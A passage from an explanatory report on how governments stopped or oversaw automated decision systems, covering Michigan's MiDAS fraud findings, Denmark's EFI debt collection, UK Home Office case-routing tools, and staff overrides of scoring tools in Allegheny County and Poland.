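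Moffet-Massey ordered the stop because staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often. According to Government Technology, the system last decided fraud cases without human backup on 7 August 2015. In September, an official at the US Department of Labor warned her that federal rules required a complete investigation before any fraud finding and did not let an automated system make the finding. She defended the process as legal, replying that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department formally found a violation in November.

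### How many findings were wrong

In December 2016, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure, that 93% of the fraud findings in the state's first check were wrong. The state had reviewed 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The computer had decided these cases on its own, and the state still had tens of thousands of others to check.

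The completed review gave a lower figure. In August 2017, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported the results for everyone who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed:

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | About 34,200 | 85% |
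| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | About 9,900 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | About 44,100 | 70% |

The 85% figure is the better estimate for fully automated findings because it covers many more of them. It is also closer to an error rate than the results of appeals are. Open Minds describes the 8% of findings upheld on appeal as a 92% error rate, but people with a strong case were probably more likely to appeal, and the state's review covered the people who hadn't appealed.

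Some people whose fraud findings were reversed still owed money. According to the Talent Investment Agency, which oversaw UIA, most of the people with reversed findings had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In their cases, UIA's mistake was to accuse them of fraud and impose a penalty, which could be four times the debt.

The agency's earlier figures cast some doubt on this account. In May 2017 it had reversed 6,872 findings in cases with some staff involvement, 72% of them because it had averaged wages over a quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If the agency couldn't tell which weeks someone had worked, it couldn't be sure it had overpaid them.

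Staff involvement roughly halved the share of wrong findings, but it was still very high at 44%, and the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. Adding a person achieves little if that person has to apply the same faulty rule. Staff used the same logic trees as the software, so an investigator who followed them would also treat an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

### What staff review changed

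Since August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency has allowed only trained staff to make fraud findings. A federal settlement in February 2017 committed the agency to this and other reforms, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, to get wage records that it could assign to particular weeks, and to delay collection during appeals. The legislature later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

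The most important change may have been in how the agency treated missing information. Under MiDAS, a claimant's silence counted as proof of fraud. In the 2017 review, staff reversed any finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. Employers often failed to do so, and the missing information then counted in the claimant's favour.

The review also suggests that the caseload was small enough for human review to have been a realistic alternative from the start, even though a new investigation probably takes longer than a second look at a closed file. In a new investigation, someone has to question the claimant and follow up with the employer. The agency had made about 67,700 fraud findings in 22 months, or roughly 3,000 a month, including the 4,955 cases that appeals had already settled. Between January and early May 2017, staff reviewed 14,454 old cases,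 about 3,600 a month.

Switching off automation did not make the Michigan agency reliable. In the 12 months to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions, though some of these appeals probably concerned decisions from before the change. Bridge Michigan later reported on a woman whom the agency had cleared of fraud. The state was still taking almost $300 from her benefits every two weeks to recover a debt it put at nearly $2,600. Whatever the cause, reversing a fraud finding helps only if collection also stops.

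### Refunds and a lawsuit that lasted until 2024

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In its May count, only 13% of the reversed cases led to a refund. In many of the others the agency had never collected anything, so refunds leave out much of the harm. When Cahoo filed for bankruptcy in 2016, her debts included the agency's demand, and the agency opposed canceling that debt because of her supposed fraud. It changed its decision on her case in early 2017.

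The state repaid the money it had taken but fought claims for further damages, according to Michigan Public (2022). The main state case, which Grant Bauserman and two others filed in 2015, reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In 2019 the court limited the possible claimants to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). This excluded anyone who had lost money in the system's first 17 months. In July 2022 the court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that the claimants could seek damages for violations of the state constitution.

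The state settled for $20 million three months later. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024), more than eight years after the agency stopped the automated findings. *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error* (Ferguson, 2023) reports that an appeals court in the separate federal lawsuit sharply criticised the system but ruled that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury.

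### The rest of MiDAS kept running

Michigan had stopped automating one type of decision, but MiDAS continued to process claims and the agency still relied on it to detect possible fraud. WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that the agency made the opposite mistake during the pandemic, paying more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that auditors found the agency had programmed the fraud software incorrectly and had set penalties too low about half the time. These losses came from a period of exceptional demand and from software that the agency had kept, so they should not be blamed on the return of staff review.

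In November 2022 the agency chose Deloitte, which also runs Michigan's Medicaid system, to replace MiDAS. The new system was to be fully operational in 2025 and cost more than $78 million over ten years (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace aging computer system*, 2022). The agency later postponed the launch of the first part, for employers' taxes, to 23 February 2026 (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Michigan Employer Advisor January 2026*, 2026) and promised all users access that summer.

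The claimants' version, MiUI, has since gone live after a week-long shutdown, according to CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*. People could not file claims that week, but the agency told them they could file afterwards without penalty. It also warned that some might receive a notice saying they were late, and said staff would sort this out. In 2014, a late reply could have led to an automatic fraud finding.

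### Denmark stops collecting automatically

When a Danish municipality or other public body can't recover a debt through bills and reminders, it can pass the debt to the state. In 2015 the tax administration, SKAT, collected these debts. It had planned to do so through a rule-based system called Et Fælles Inddrivelsessystem ("a common collection system"), or EFI. The part of SKAT's modernisation programme that included EFI began in May 2006, according to Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office. The first part of EFI went live in September 2013, a month before MiDAS began deciding fraud cases.

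To collect a debt lawfully, an agency has to know who owes it, how much is still owed and whether it is too old to enforce. A human collector who sees a doubtful date can set the case aside and ask about it. Software without a rule for doubtful dates may keep collecting a debt that has lapsed.

EFI's launch caused significant problems in 2013, and the total amount of unpaid debt was uncertain, according to Rigsrevisionen's *Report on SKAT's management of arrears* (2014). The consulting firm Accenture later analysed EFI and a connected system, DMI. Its draft report described faults too fundamental to ever repair, according to DKNyt's *Rapport*, which relays a story from the newspaper Berlingske. Accenture advised SKAT to avoid using either system in the short term and to consider replacing both in the long term.

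In September 2015 the government suspended all automatic collection and decided to close EFI, as the responsible minister confirmed in a parliamentary reply, Folketinget's *REU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 656*. This went much further than Michigan's stop or the Australian pause of July 2024, which both at first covered a single type of decision. In November 2015 the state auditors, who report to parliament, criticised the tax ministry for failing to give SKAT a secure basis for its work. They were especially critical of the years 2011 to 2013, according to CPH Post's *Tax authority roundly criticised* (2015). Their criticism therefore largely concerned decisions made before EFI went live.

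The successor is called Public Sector Revenue Management (PSRM). In the 2020–21 parliamentary year, at least five years after the suspension, the government told Folketinget that it had finished developing PSRM. It expected to exceed the overall budget of DKK 1,291.4 million by 0.9%, a small overrun for a large public IT project. But the state was still collecting some debts through DMI, which officials called the temporary collection system. DMI was one of the two systems that Accenture had advised SKAT to stop using.

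New software could not correct the old records. In the following parliamentary year, a minister told Folketinget that the recovery had proved more complex and extensive than the government had assumed. EFI had left doubts about whether debts were too old to enforce, and officials had also found data errors in large parts of the debt records. The minister agreed with the state auditors that progress had been slower than he wanted, and said the clean-up was necessary to make collection lawful.

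### How much of the debt growth came from the closure

Danish arrears were already rising before the closure of EFI in September 2015, so the closure may not explain all of the later increase. In the 2012–13 parliamentary year, before EFI went live, a minister told Folketinget that arrears had continued to grow despite extra resources and stronger collection powers. SKAT had also missed planned efficiency gains because EFI was late. Rigsrevisionen found that arrears were still increasing in 2014, when EFI was running.

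The growth therefore had at least four causes. Some of it continued a trend from before EFI, some came from the delay and the faulty launch, and some came from bad records that would have hampered any collector. The closure itself accounts only for money that SKAT could have collected lawfully if it had kept the automation running.

Suppose, using invented figures, that arrears grew by DKK 4 billion a year before a closure and by DKK 9 billion in the year after it. Growth after the closure was 5 billion above the earlier trend. If 2 billion of that consists of debts whose age or amount nobody could verify, the agency could not safely have collected them with the old system either, so the closure cost at most 3 billion. Even this may overstate the loss, since some people will never be able to pay and others will pay later.

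In Denmark the increase is even harder to calculate because the total was already uncertain before the closure. If auditors don't trust the 2013 figure, subtracting it from a later one gives an unreliable result. Corrections to the records can also change the total without anyone paying or borrowing money.

### What stopping and continuing cost

Both governments stopped a process that took money from people, so neither needed a fallback on the day it stopped. The costs of stopping fell mainly on the state and, in Denmark, on the municipalities and other bodies waiting for SKAT to collect debts owed to them.

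| | Michigan fraud findings | Danish debt collection |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the stop | One type of decision | All automatic collection |
| Fallback | Trained staff decided each case | Years later, collection still ran partly through an old temporary system |
| Data quality | Quarterly wages that staff often couldn't assign to weeks, and old converted records | Errors in large parts of the debt records and doubts about which debts had lapsed |
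| Cost of stopping | Staff time, and valid penalties imposed later or not at all | Lawful debts left uncollected, and years of correcting records |
| Cost of continuing | About 2,000 wrong fraud findings a month, followed by refunds and damages | A risk of taking money for debts that the state could no longer enforce |

The Michigan estimate of 2,000 a month is the roughly 44,100 reversed findings divided by 22 months. The state upheld about 15% of the fully automated findings on review, so stopping earlier would have delayed some justified penalties. But the agency could still have investigated those cases by hand, and a delayed penalty does much less harm than a false accusation that ends in bankruptcy.

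Michigan had data problems too. A September 2014 report by CSG, quoted by Government Technology, said that tasks from older cases made up 33% of the agency's workload and were more complicated partly because the agency had converted the data from its old system. But a reviewer who couldn't establish when someone had worked could withdraw the accusation. A Danish official who can't establish the age of a debt may still have to find out, because withdrawing every doubtful debt would give up money that people really owe.

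The size of the task also matters. If an agency has to check a million debts by hand at 20 minutes each, the work takes about 333,000 hours, or a year for almost 200 people. If half the cases also need a letter to the original creditor and another 40 minutes once the reply arrives, the total doubles. Hiring 400 people for a year would be expensive but possible for a national government. However, the new staff would need training, and the original creditors may have lost their records too.

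An agency can reduce this cost by starting with large, recent debts for which the creditor has good records and leaving small, old ones until last. It could also write off debts that would cost more to check than they would bring in. Postponing the difficult cases works only for a while, though, because some debts may lapse during a suspension unless lawmakers extend the time limit.

PSRM's price should not be counted entirely as a cost of switching off EFI, because Denmark would have needed a new system anyway if Accenture was right that nobody could repair EFI. Keeping EFI running until PSRM was ready would have avoided the gap in collection, but SKAT would have spent those years collecting debts with software whose faults it could not fix.

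### The study of 61 cancelled systems

Michigan and Denmark are only two cases, both well known partly because they went so badly. For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues looked more widely and found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. They asked researchers and civil society groups for examples, then searched news stories, government documents and websites. They also studied 12 cases in more depth, including MiDAS, and interviewed 23 people.

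They counted every factor that seemed to have contributed to a cancellation, so one system can appear several times:

| Factor | Systems, out of 61 |
|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
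| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the system | 3 |

Governments seldom gave up these systems for just one reason. Almost every case with a critical government review also had critical media coverage. Michigan fits this pattern only partly. Its automated findings attracted bad press and a lawsuit, but Moffet-Massey said she stopped them because her own staff had raised concerns.

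Only 31 of the 61 systems were already in use when governments stopped them. Pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many on police use of facial recognition, stopped another 18. Nine ended after a pilot and three during development. A city that bans a tool before its police depend on it has no caseload to take over and no records to repair. At most about half of the sample is therefore relevant to the problem that Michigan and Denmark faced.

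The study can show that governments do cancel automated systems and why, but not how often attempts to cancel them succeed, because it includes only systems that someone stopped. Its list of 61 systems would look the same whether governments had tried to stop 70 or 700. Doubts about effectiveness played a part in half of the cancellations the researchers found. This is a narrower finding than the one they present in an article for The Conversation, where they describe how often systems are cancelled for being less effective than expected as one of their most important findings.

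The list probably also overstates the role of journalists and campaigners in cancellations, because a cancellation that made the news is easier to find than one that an agency carried out quietly. To learn whether media coverage makes cancellation more likely, researchers would also need to study systems that received bad coverage and stayed in use. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and that, without government registers of automated systems, they could not identify patterns with certainty.

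"Success" would also need a definition. MiDAS counts as one cancelled system because Michigan ended its automated fraud findings, but the agency kept using the software for about another decade. Someone might call the Michigan case a success because the false findings stopped, or a failure because people waited until 2024 for damages.

A better study would start from a register of systems in use and record every serious attempt to stop one, including failed ones. After one year and again after five, researchers would measure the backlog, the error rate under the fallback and the share of harmed people who had received compensation. The second check matters because some problems take years to appear. In Denmark, a check after one year would have come well before the government finished building EFI's replacement.

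## UK immigration tools that sort cases

The automated systems that Michigan and Denmark stopped made decisions or collected money. The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, has used software for an earlier step called case routing, which sorts cases into queues, priorities or levels of scrutiny before anyone decides them. An officer still makes the decision, but the software has influenced when they open the case, how long they spend on it and how suspicious they are at the start.

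Routing is harder to control than a final decision. Someone who is refused a visa knows about the refusal and may be able to challenge it, but someone whose application spent two extra months in a slow queue may never learn that there was a queue. An officer who disagrees with the rating can still grant the visa but can't undo the delay. A case that stays at the bottom of a long list may never get a decision for an officer to override.

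### The visa streaming tool

From at least 2015, the Home Office used an algorithm known as the streaming tool to rate visa applications red, amber or green, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). The software reportedly rated each application before passing it to a human assessor, according to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon racist visa algorithm* quotes a description of green as a fast lane, the middle rating as a slow lane and red as "a full digital pat-down". Officials scrutinised applications with higher risk scores intensively, treated them more sceptically and took longer to decide them, according to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020). This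 is one side's account, since Monckton's barristers acted against the Home Office.

Nationality was one of the tool's inputs. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office admitted having a list of countries more likely to be deemed a risk but would not name them. The public knew little about the other inputs or how the tool combined them. The list suggests that the tool worked at least partly by fixed rules.

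The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, argued that the list reinforced itself because biased enforcement and visa statistics helped keep a country on it, and applicants from that country then faced extra scrutiny that produced more refusals.

An invented example shows how this could happen even if every refusal is correct. Countries A and B each have 10,000 applicants, 1,000 of whom should be refused because of a false document or for another valid reason. The tool rates country A green, and a quick check finds 20% of these cases, so officers refuse 200 people. It rates country B red, and a full check finds 80%, so officers refuse 800. The following year, an analyst compares the refusal rates of 2% and 8% and keeps country B on the list. Appeals would not reveal the mistake, because all 800 refusals were justified. Nobody is looking for the 800 people from country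 A who received visas but should have been refused.

Refusal rates alone can't show whether country B has more invalid applications, because they also depend on how closely officers examined each application. If country B does have more, some extra scrutiny might be reasonable.

JCWI and Foxglove, a legal non-profit, began a judicial review and argued that the tool was discriminatory under the Equality Act 2010 and irrational. They asked for an order to stop the Home Office using it until someone had reviewed how it worked. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers replied that the department would stop using the tool pending a redesign, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). The department stopped using it on 7 August. It expected to finish the redesign by 30 October and planned to assess how the interim process would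 affect equality and data protection.

The Home Office therefore stopped the tool within days of its letter, whereas Australia's employment department took ten months from the first warning to pause its cancellations. A sorting tool is comparatively easy to switch off because officers already decide the cases and can take them in order of arrival while managers work out something better. But the Home Office withdrew the tool before a court could rule on it, so no judge decided whether it had discriminated or whether its successor could use nationality. The order the claimants wanted would have protected only future applicants, not people the Home Office had already refused.

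### How IPIC picks the next case

Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) is rule-based software that recommends people for immigration enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year making freedom-of-information requests before it obtained some details about it, as the group recounts in *Automating the hostile environment*.

The Home Office explained IPIC to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), each rule includes or excludes certain conditions to suggest the next action staff should consider for a person. The rules start with the widest possible pool of records, which managers then narrow. The Home Office said it did not use IPIC to decide visa applications, removal directions or immigration bail.

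The managers' version of the Home Office's *Identify & Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) Returns Preparation 2 Service Reference Manual* (2023) describes how managers control the queue of cases. A manager creates a work group, filters the recommendations by age, nationality, location and the dates when people have to report to the authorities, and chooses an order of priority. The manager can include only certain nationalities or exclude them. Caseworkers then click "Get Next" to receive the next case. The filters can run continuously, adding and removing people as their records change, until a manager stops them.

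Changing these filters is far easier than changing a Medicaid system through a contractor. The Home Office writes the rules itself, and the software shows managers how many cases a new filter will add to or remove from the group before they confirm it. This ease also lets a manager change who gets enforcement attention without people outside the department knowing.

A work group with 1,500 recommendations and enough staff to review 60 a day would finish in 25 working days if nothing else arrived, but would never reach them if 60 higher-priority cases arrived every day. Managers can also create work groups with no caseworkers, and a case that an officer puts on hold stays on hold until someone changes its status. The manual restricts holds to short periods but sets no time limit.

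Waiting in this queue may help one person by delaying enforcement against them, but it may also prolong uncertainty for another who wants the Home Office to settle their case.

### More explanation to reject than to accept

The manual confirms that officers have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one:

| Stage | Accepting | Rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | Check Atlas and any other Home Office systems | Check Atlas and any other Home Office systems |
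| In IPIC | Click "Accept", then "Submit" | Click "Reject", tick at least one reason, write an explanation, then click "Confirm" |
| In the main case records | Record any updates and confirm having done so | Make updates where applicable |

Atlas, the Home Office's main casework system, had fully replaced an older one by November 2025, according to the department's *Transforming our caseworking system to improve outcomes for our users* (2025). Officers must also update Atlas when they accept a recommendation, so the total difference in effort between accepting and rejecting may be smaller than the difference in clicks within IPIC.

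Officers' explanations help the Home Office find faults in the rules or the data. But asking officers for an explanation only when they disagree with a recommendation may discourage them from disagreeing, mostly in doubtful cases. Suppose an officer receives eight doubtful recommendations a day and each explanation takes three minutes. Rejecting all eight takes 24 minutes longer than accepting them, so an officer who is behind on the day's work may accept them all. If half of those recommendations are wrong, four people a day move closer to inappropriate enforcement action.

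There are no published acceptance figures to show whether this happens. The Home Office could produce them, because IPIC counts accepted, rejected and held recommendations and records who decided each one. Even a 95% acceptance rate would not settle the question, since the rules might be very good or the officers careless. Researchers have measured how often staff override other tools in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and in Poland, but IPIC needs its own test. The Home Office could ask half of its teams to give a short reason for every decision, then have independent officers recheck a sample of accepted recommendations from both halves.

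### What the Home Office says about human review

The Home Office told the ICO that a person reviews every IPIC recommendation whenever a decision would affect a migrant. It said it set no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encouraged staff to reject inappropriate ones. Staff who accept a recommendation must still add it to the casework system before the action happens. The department also said it checked all its rules and data every year using random samples.

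The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC in November 2024, but it was deciding whether the department could keep parts of the documents secret, not whether IPIC complied with data protection law. It relied on the Home Office's explanations and on user guides, which set out what officers should do. Neither is good evidence of how carefully officers review recommendations when they have many to get through.

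The assurance about human review also covers only the people IPIC recommends. If a rule wrongly leaves someone out, there is no recommendation for an officer to reject. The annual checks could find such errors if the Home Office samples from all the records a rule searches, but not if it samples only from the recommendations. Its description of the checks leaves unclear which it does.

On 18 August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second algorithm, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool. The group's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* says that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage officers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. The group argues that some decisions may therefore be automated in practice, which data protection law restricts. The manual supports the point about design but isn't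 evidence of how officers respond to it. As of May 2026 Privacy International had reported no outcome.

A legal challenge to another Home Office tool, which screens couples for sham marriages, also concerns human review. A "fail" result can trigger an investigation. The legal charity Public Law Project argues in *Legal action launched over sham marriage screening algorithm* that if officers don't always review these results, the Home Secretary has unlawfully delegated a decision the law gives to her office.

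The Home Office defends its secrecy about IPIC by arguing that people could use the details to make their cases low priority and so avoid enforcement. This is plausible for exact rules and thresholds. The person who requested the documents replied that migrants would also need to know each factor's weight and be able to control those factors. The Home Office's argument is much weaker for aggregate figures, such as the share of recommendations that officers reject, because nobody could use them to avoid enforcement.

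In February 2024 the government announced that all central departments would have to publish records of their algorithmic tools. IPIC does not appear to have an entry in the public collection, *Algorithmic transparency records*, though this could be because the government's guidance, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, allows exemptions. In October 2026, *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, still called the tool opaque. According to Open Rights Group's *AI being embedded across immigration system in ‘near total secrecy’*, officials routinely cite national security to refuse information about AI in immigration or redact it until it is meaningless. The disclosed IPIC manual contains useful information about the review process, but the Home Office has blacked out many of the filters that determine whose case comes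 first.

### The border watchlist that officers could not correct

A regulator's decision in November 2026 shows what can happen when staff can't correct the records used for routing. On 2 October 2024 the Home Office introduced Helios, which lets border officers search several watchlists. A match can lead to extra checks on the traveller.

Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. Under Helios, only the owner of the original data could correct them, and officers had no dedicated way to report a mistake. The Home Office also told staff not to include personal information in their reports, which made it almost impossible to identify the wrong record. Between 2 and 11 October, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer change the records, according to the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*.

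The Home Office introduced a temporary reporting form on 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026 officers had used it to report over 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. Both figures cover only problems that officers noticed. The ICO reprimanded the department for breaching the legal requirement to keep personal data accurate, as Biometric Update's *ICO reprimands UK Home Office over border watchlist errors* explains.

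A border officer who realises that a match is wrong can let the traveller through, but this does little to control how the system routes people unless someone also corrects the data behind the match. Otherwise, the system may send the same person for extra checks on their next trip.

### Checking and moving cases

Practical control over routing starts with random checks of cases that the software ranked low or left out. In the invented visa example, the Home Office could have fully checked 500 randomly chosen applications from country A. About 50 would have had a valid ground for refusal, and officers would have found 40 of those. That is 8% of the applications checked, the same rate as for country B. If a full check takes 30 minutes and a quick one takes five, this would take about 208 extra hours. The Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, who inspects the Home Office's immigration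 work, would be well placed to check the results independently.

Someone also needs the power to move a case to another queue soon enough to make a difference. IPIC managers can already do this by changing a filter or allocating selected cases by hand. A caseworker who spots an urgent case at the bottom of the list needs a quick way to get a manager to move it. The person affected or their lawyer also needs a way to request a move, which they can do only if the Home Office tells them that a queue exists and whom to contact.

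Moving individual cases will not help much if staff never reach the lower priorities. Moon and Guha compare strict ranking with a system that gives every category a fixed share of the resource. A team with 100 hours a week might spend 70 on high-priority cases, 20 on medium ones and 10 on low ones. Some urgent cases would wait longer, but staff would open at least some cases in every category.

Finally, the department could publish how many cases staff move between queues, in which direction and after how long. A low number could mean that the software sorts well or that staff rarely question it, so the figure is most useful alongside the random checks. For example, if staff move 100 of 10,000 low-priority cases but a random check finds that 6% were in the wrong queue, about 600 cases needed moving and staff missed at least 500.

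## Staff overrides in Allegheny County and Poland

Child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and job-centre staff in Poland could both overrule a computed score. Staff in Allegheny rejected about a third of the tool's strongest recommendations, while those in Poland changed fewer than one result in a hundred. The higher rate in Allegheny is not enough to show that staff there had more control, because neither rate measures whether staff overruled the right cases.

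### How the Allegheny tool scores a call

When someone phones Allegheny County's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate the family. Staff call opening an investigation "screening in" the case and closing the case without one "screening it out." In August 2016 the county gave screeners the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses statistical prediction to score each case from 1 to 20. The county intended the tool to help when a call gave too little information.

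*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool worked in its first year and a half. Its developers trained two models on the county's records from April 2010 to July 2014. One estimates how likely a child is to enter care outside the home, and the other how likely the child is to be reported again. Both use records on everyone connected with the case, including their past contact with child welfare, public benefits, the criminal justice system and behavioural health services. The software converts each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the screener only the highest score for any child in the case.

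If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". A screener can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval, so the label makes an investigation the default. Suppose one of two sisters has a placement score of 19. The screener sees 19 and the label. If her placement score is instead 15 but her score for being reported again is 19, the screener still sees 19 but no label, and can close the case without a supervisor's approval.

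Screeners have no such choice about some calls, including those alleging bodily injury or sexual abuse, because the law requires an investigation whatever the score.

### When the displayed scores were wrong

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries sometimes returned zero for information that did exist. The calculation could therefore omit, for instance, a family's earlier contact with the child-welfare system. Most displayed scores were right or nearly right, but a few were more than 12 points too low.

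The fault gave researchers a rare opportunity, because deliberately showing screeners false scores about real children would be unethical. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with screeners' decisions up to December 2017. They also looked at decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool existed. They excluded cases with no score, cases that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals.

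The tool did influence which cases screeners chose to screen in. The overall share stayed at about 45% after its launch, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for. But they screened in 71% of the cases that the correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, up from 58% before the launch.

Staff screened in 66% of all cases that displayed the mandatory label, and 57% of those that displayed it only because of a wrong score. They therefore rejected false labels more often than correct ones (43% versus fewer than 34%), but still followed most of the false ones. Some of those investigations may have been justified anyway, because the calls could have contained worrying details that weren't in any database.

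Screeners seem to have been better at spotting danger when the displayed score was too low than at discounting it when the score was too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. Screeners were much less successful with scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

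They could do this because, besides the score, they had the call itself and access to the county's data system, where the history missing from the calculation was often still correct. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who start after a tool's launch would do as well. If using a system erodes the skills needed to oversee it, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues, staff may do less well in the tenth year than results from the first year and a half suggest.

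A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. The recalculation sometimes used records that had changed since the call, for instance because staff had identified a different adult as the suspected perpetrator. The researchers thought such changes mattered less than the faulty queries. The outcomes of the visits add useful evidence because they don't depend on the model being right.

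### Did staff narrow the racial gap?

Black children in Allegheny are more likely than white children to get high scores. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, compared what staff did between 2016 and 2018 with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high risk:

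| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Staff using the tool produced a much smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. But the gap before the tool existed was almost as large as the gap with staff using it, so staff mostly kept the tool from widening the gap and did little to narrow it. De-Arteaga and colleagues likewise found that introducing the tool neither significantly reduced nor increased racial disparities.

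The hypothetical also depends on the researchers' threshold for high risk. With that threshold, the county would have investigated about 59% of Black and white children combined, whereas staff investigated about 47%. If the county had investigated only the children with a mandatory label, the gap would have been 11.7 points. That is still larger than the gap staff produced, which supports the main finding, but it suggests that the 17.9-point gap is not a fixed property of the tool.

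The county challenged the data behind the first version of this research. In April 2022 its employees told the researchers that one of the identifiers they had used for individual children contained errors, and that the county used a different dataset for its own analysis. The researchers reran the whole analysis with the county's data, which cut the number of children from 51,750 to 35,697. The racial gaps barely changed, but the tool alone went from being 4.5 percentage points more accurate than staff to 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their analysis can show which is more accurate.

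The measure of accuracy is also a problem. Accuracy meant predicting the outcomes the tool was built to predict, such as placement in care, but a county can hardly place a child in care if nobody investigates the case. Screeners are also trying to decide whether a family needs a visit now, which is different from predicting those outcomes.

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises interviews in which screeners said they had received minimal information about the tool and considered it unreliable. They had made a shared game of trying to learn how it worked. Their questioning of the scores is reassuring, but people who don't know what a score includes may count the same fact twice, once in the score and again when they read the file.

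All these figures come from the tool's first two years, so they do not show whether the county still uses it in late 2026, or in what form.

### Three profiles for unemployed people in Poland

In 2014 the Polish government required local job centres to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles, using software that followed fixed rules. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the software used 24 questions. Eight of the answers, such as age, sex and length of unemployment, came from existing records, and a job-centre counsellor entered the rest during an interview. Each answer carried points, which the software combined into scores for the person's "distance from labour market" and "job readiness".

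The profile determined what help the person could apply for. The shares below come from AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article by a researcher on public-sector data:

| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|
| I | 2–5% | A limited range, including money to start a business |
| II | About two thirds | The widest range |
| III | About 30% | Almost none of the regular programmes, and few alternatives in practice |

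A mistake between profiles II and III could therefore deny someone access to training or a subsidised job. The person had no specific right to appeal their profile and often did not know which one they had. The counsellor's power to change the profile was the most direct safeguard.

Counsellors could change a profile, but they had to type a justification. A warning highlighted in green reminded them that the system recorded every change. The ministry's handbook suggested changing a profile when a person's attitude did not seem to match their answers. Officials worried that people would lie to get better help, so they presented the override partly as a guard against lying, although it might have protected the people being profiled.

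Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures from 2015 showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Almost half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed at least one. These figures are consistent if most of them used the power only occasionally. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. If each counsellor profiled that many people once, a rate of 0.58% would mean an average of between one and two changes per counsellor. Later research reported only that the correction rate was below 4%, so the 2015 rate may not hold for the whole life of the system.

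### Why counsellors changed so few profiles

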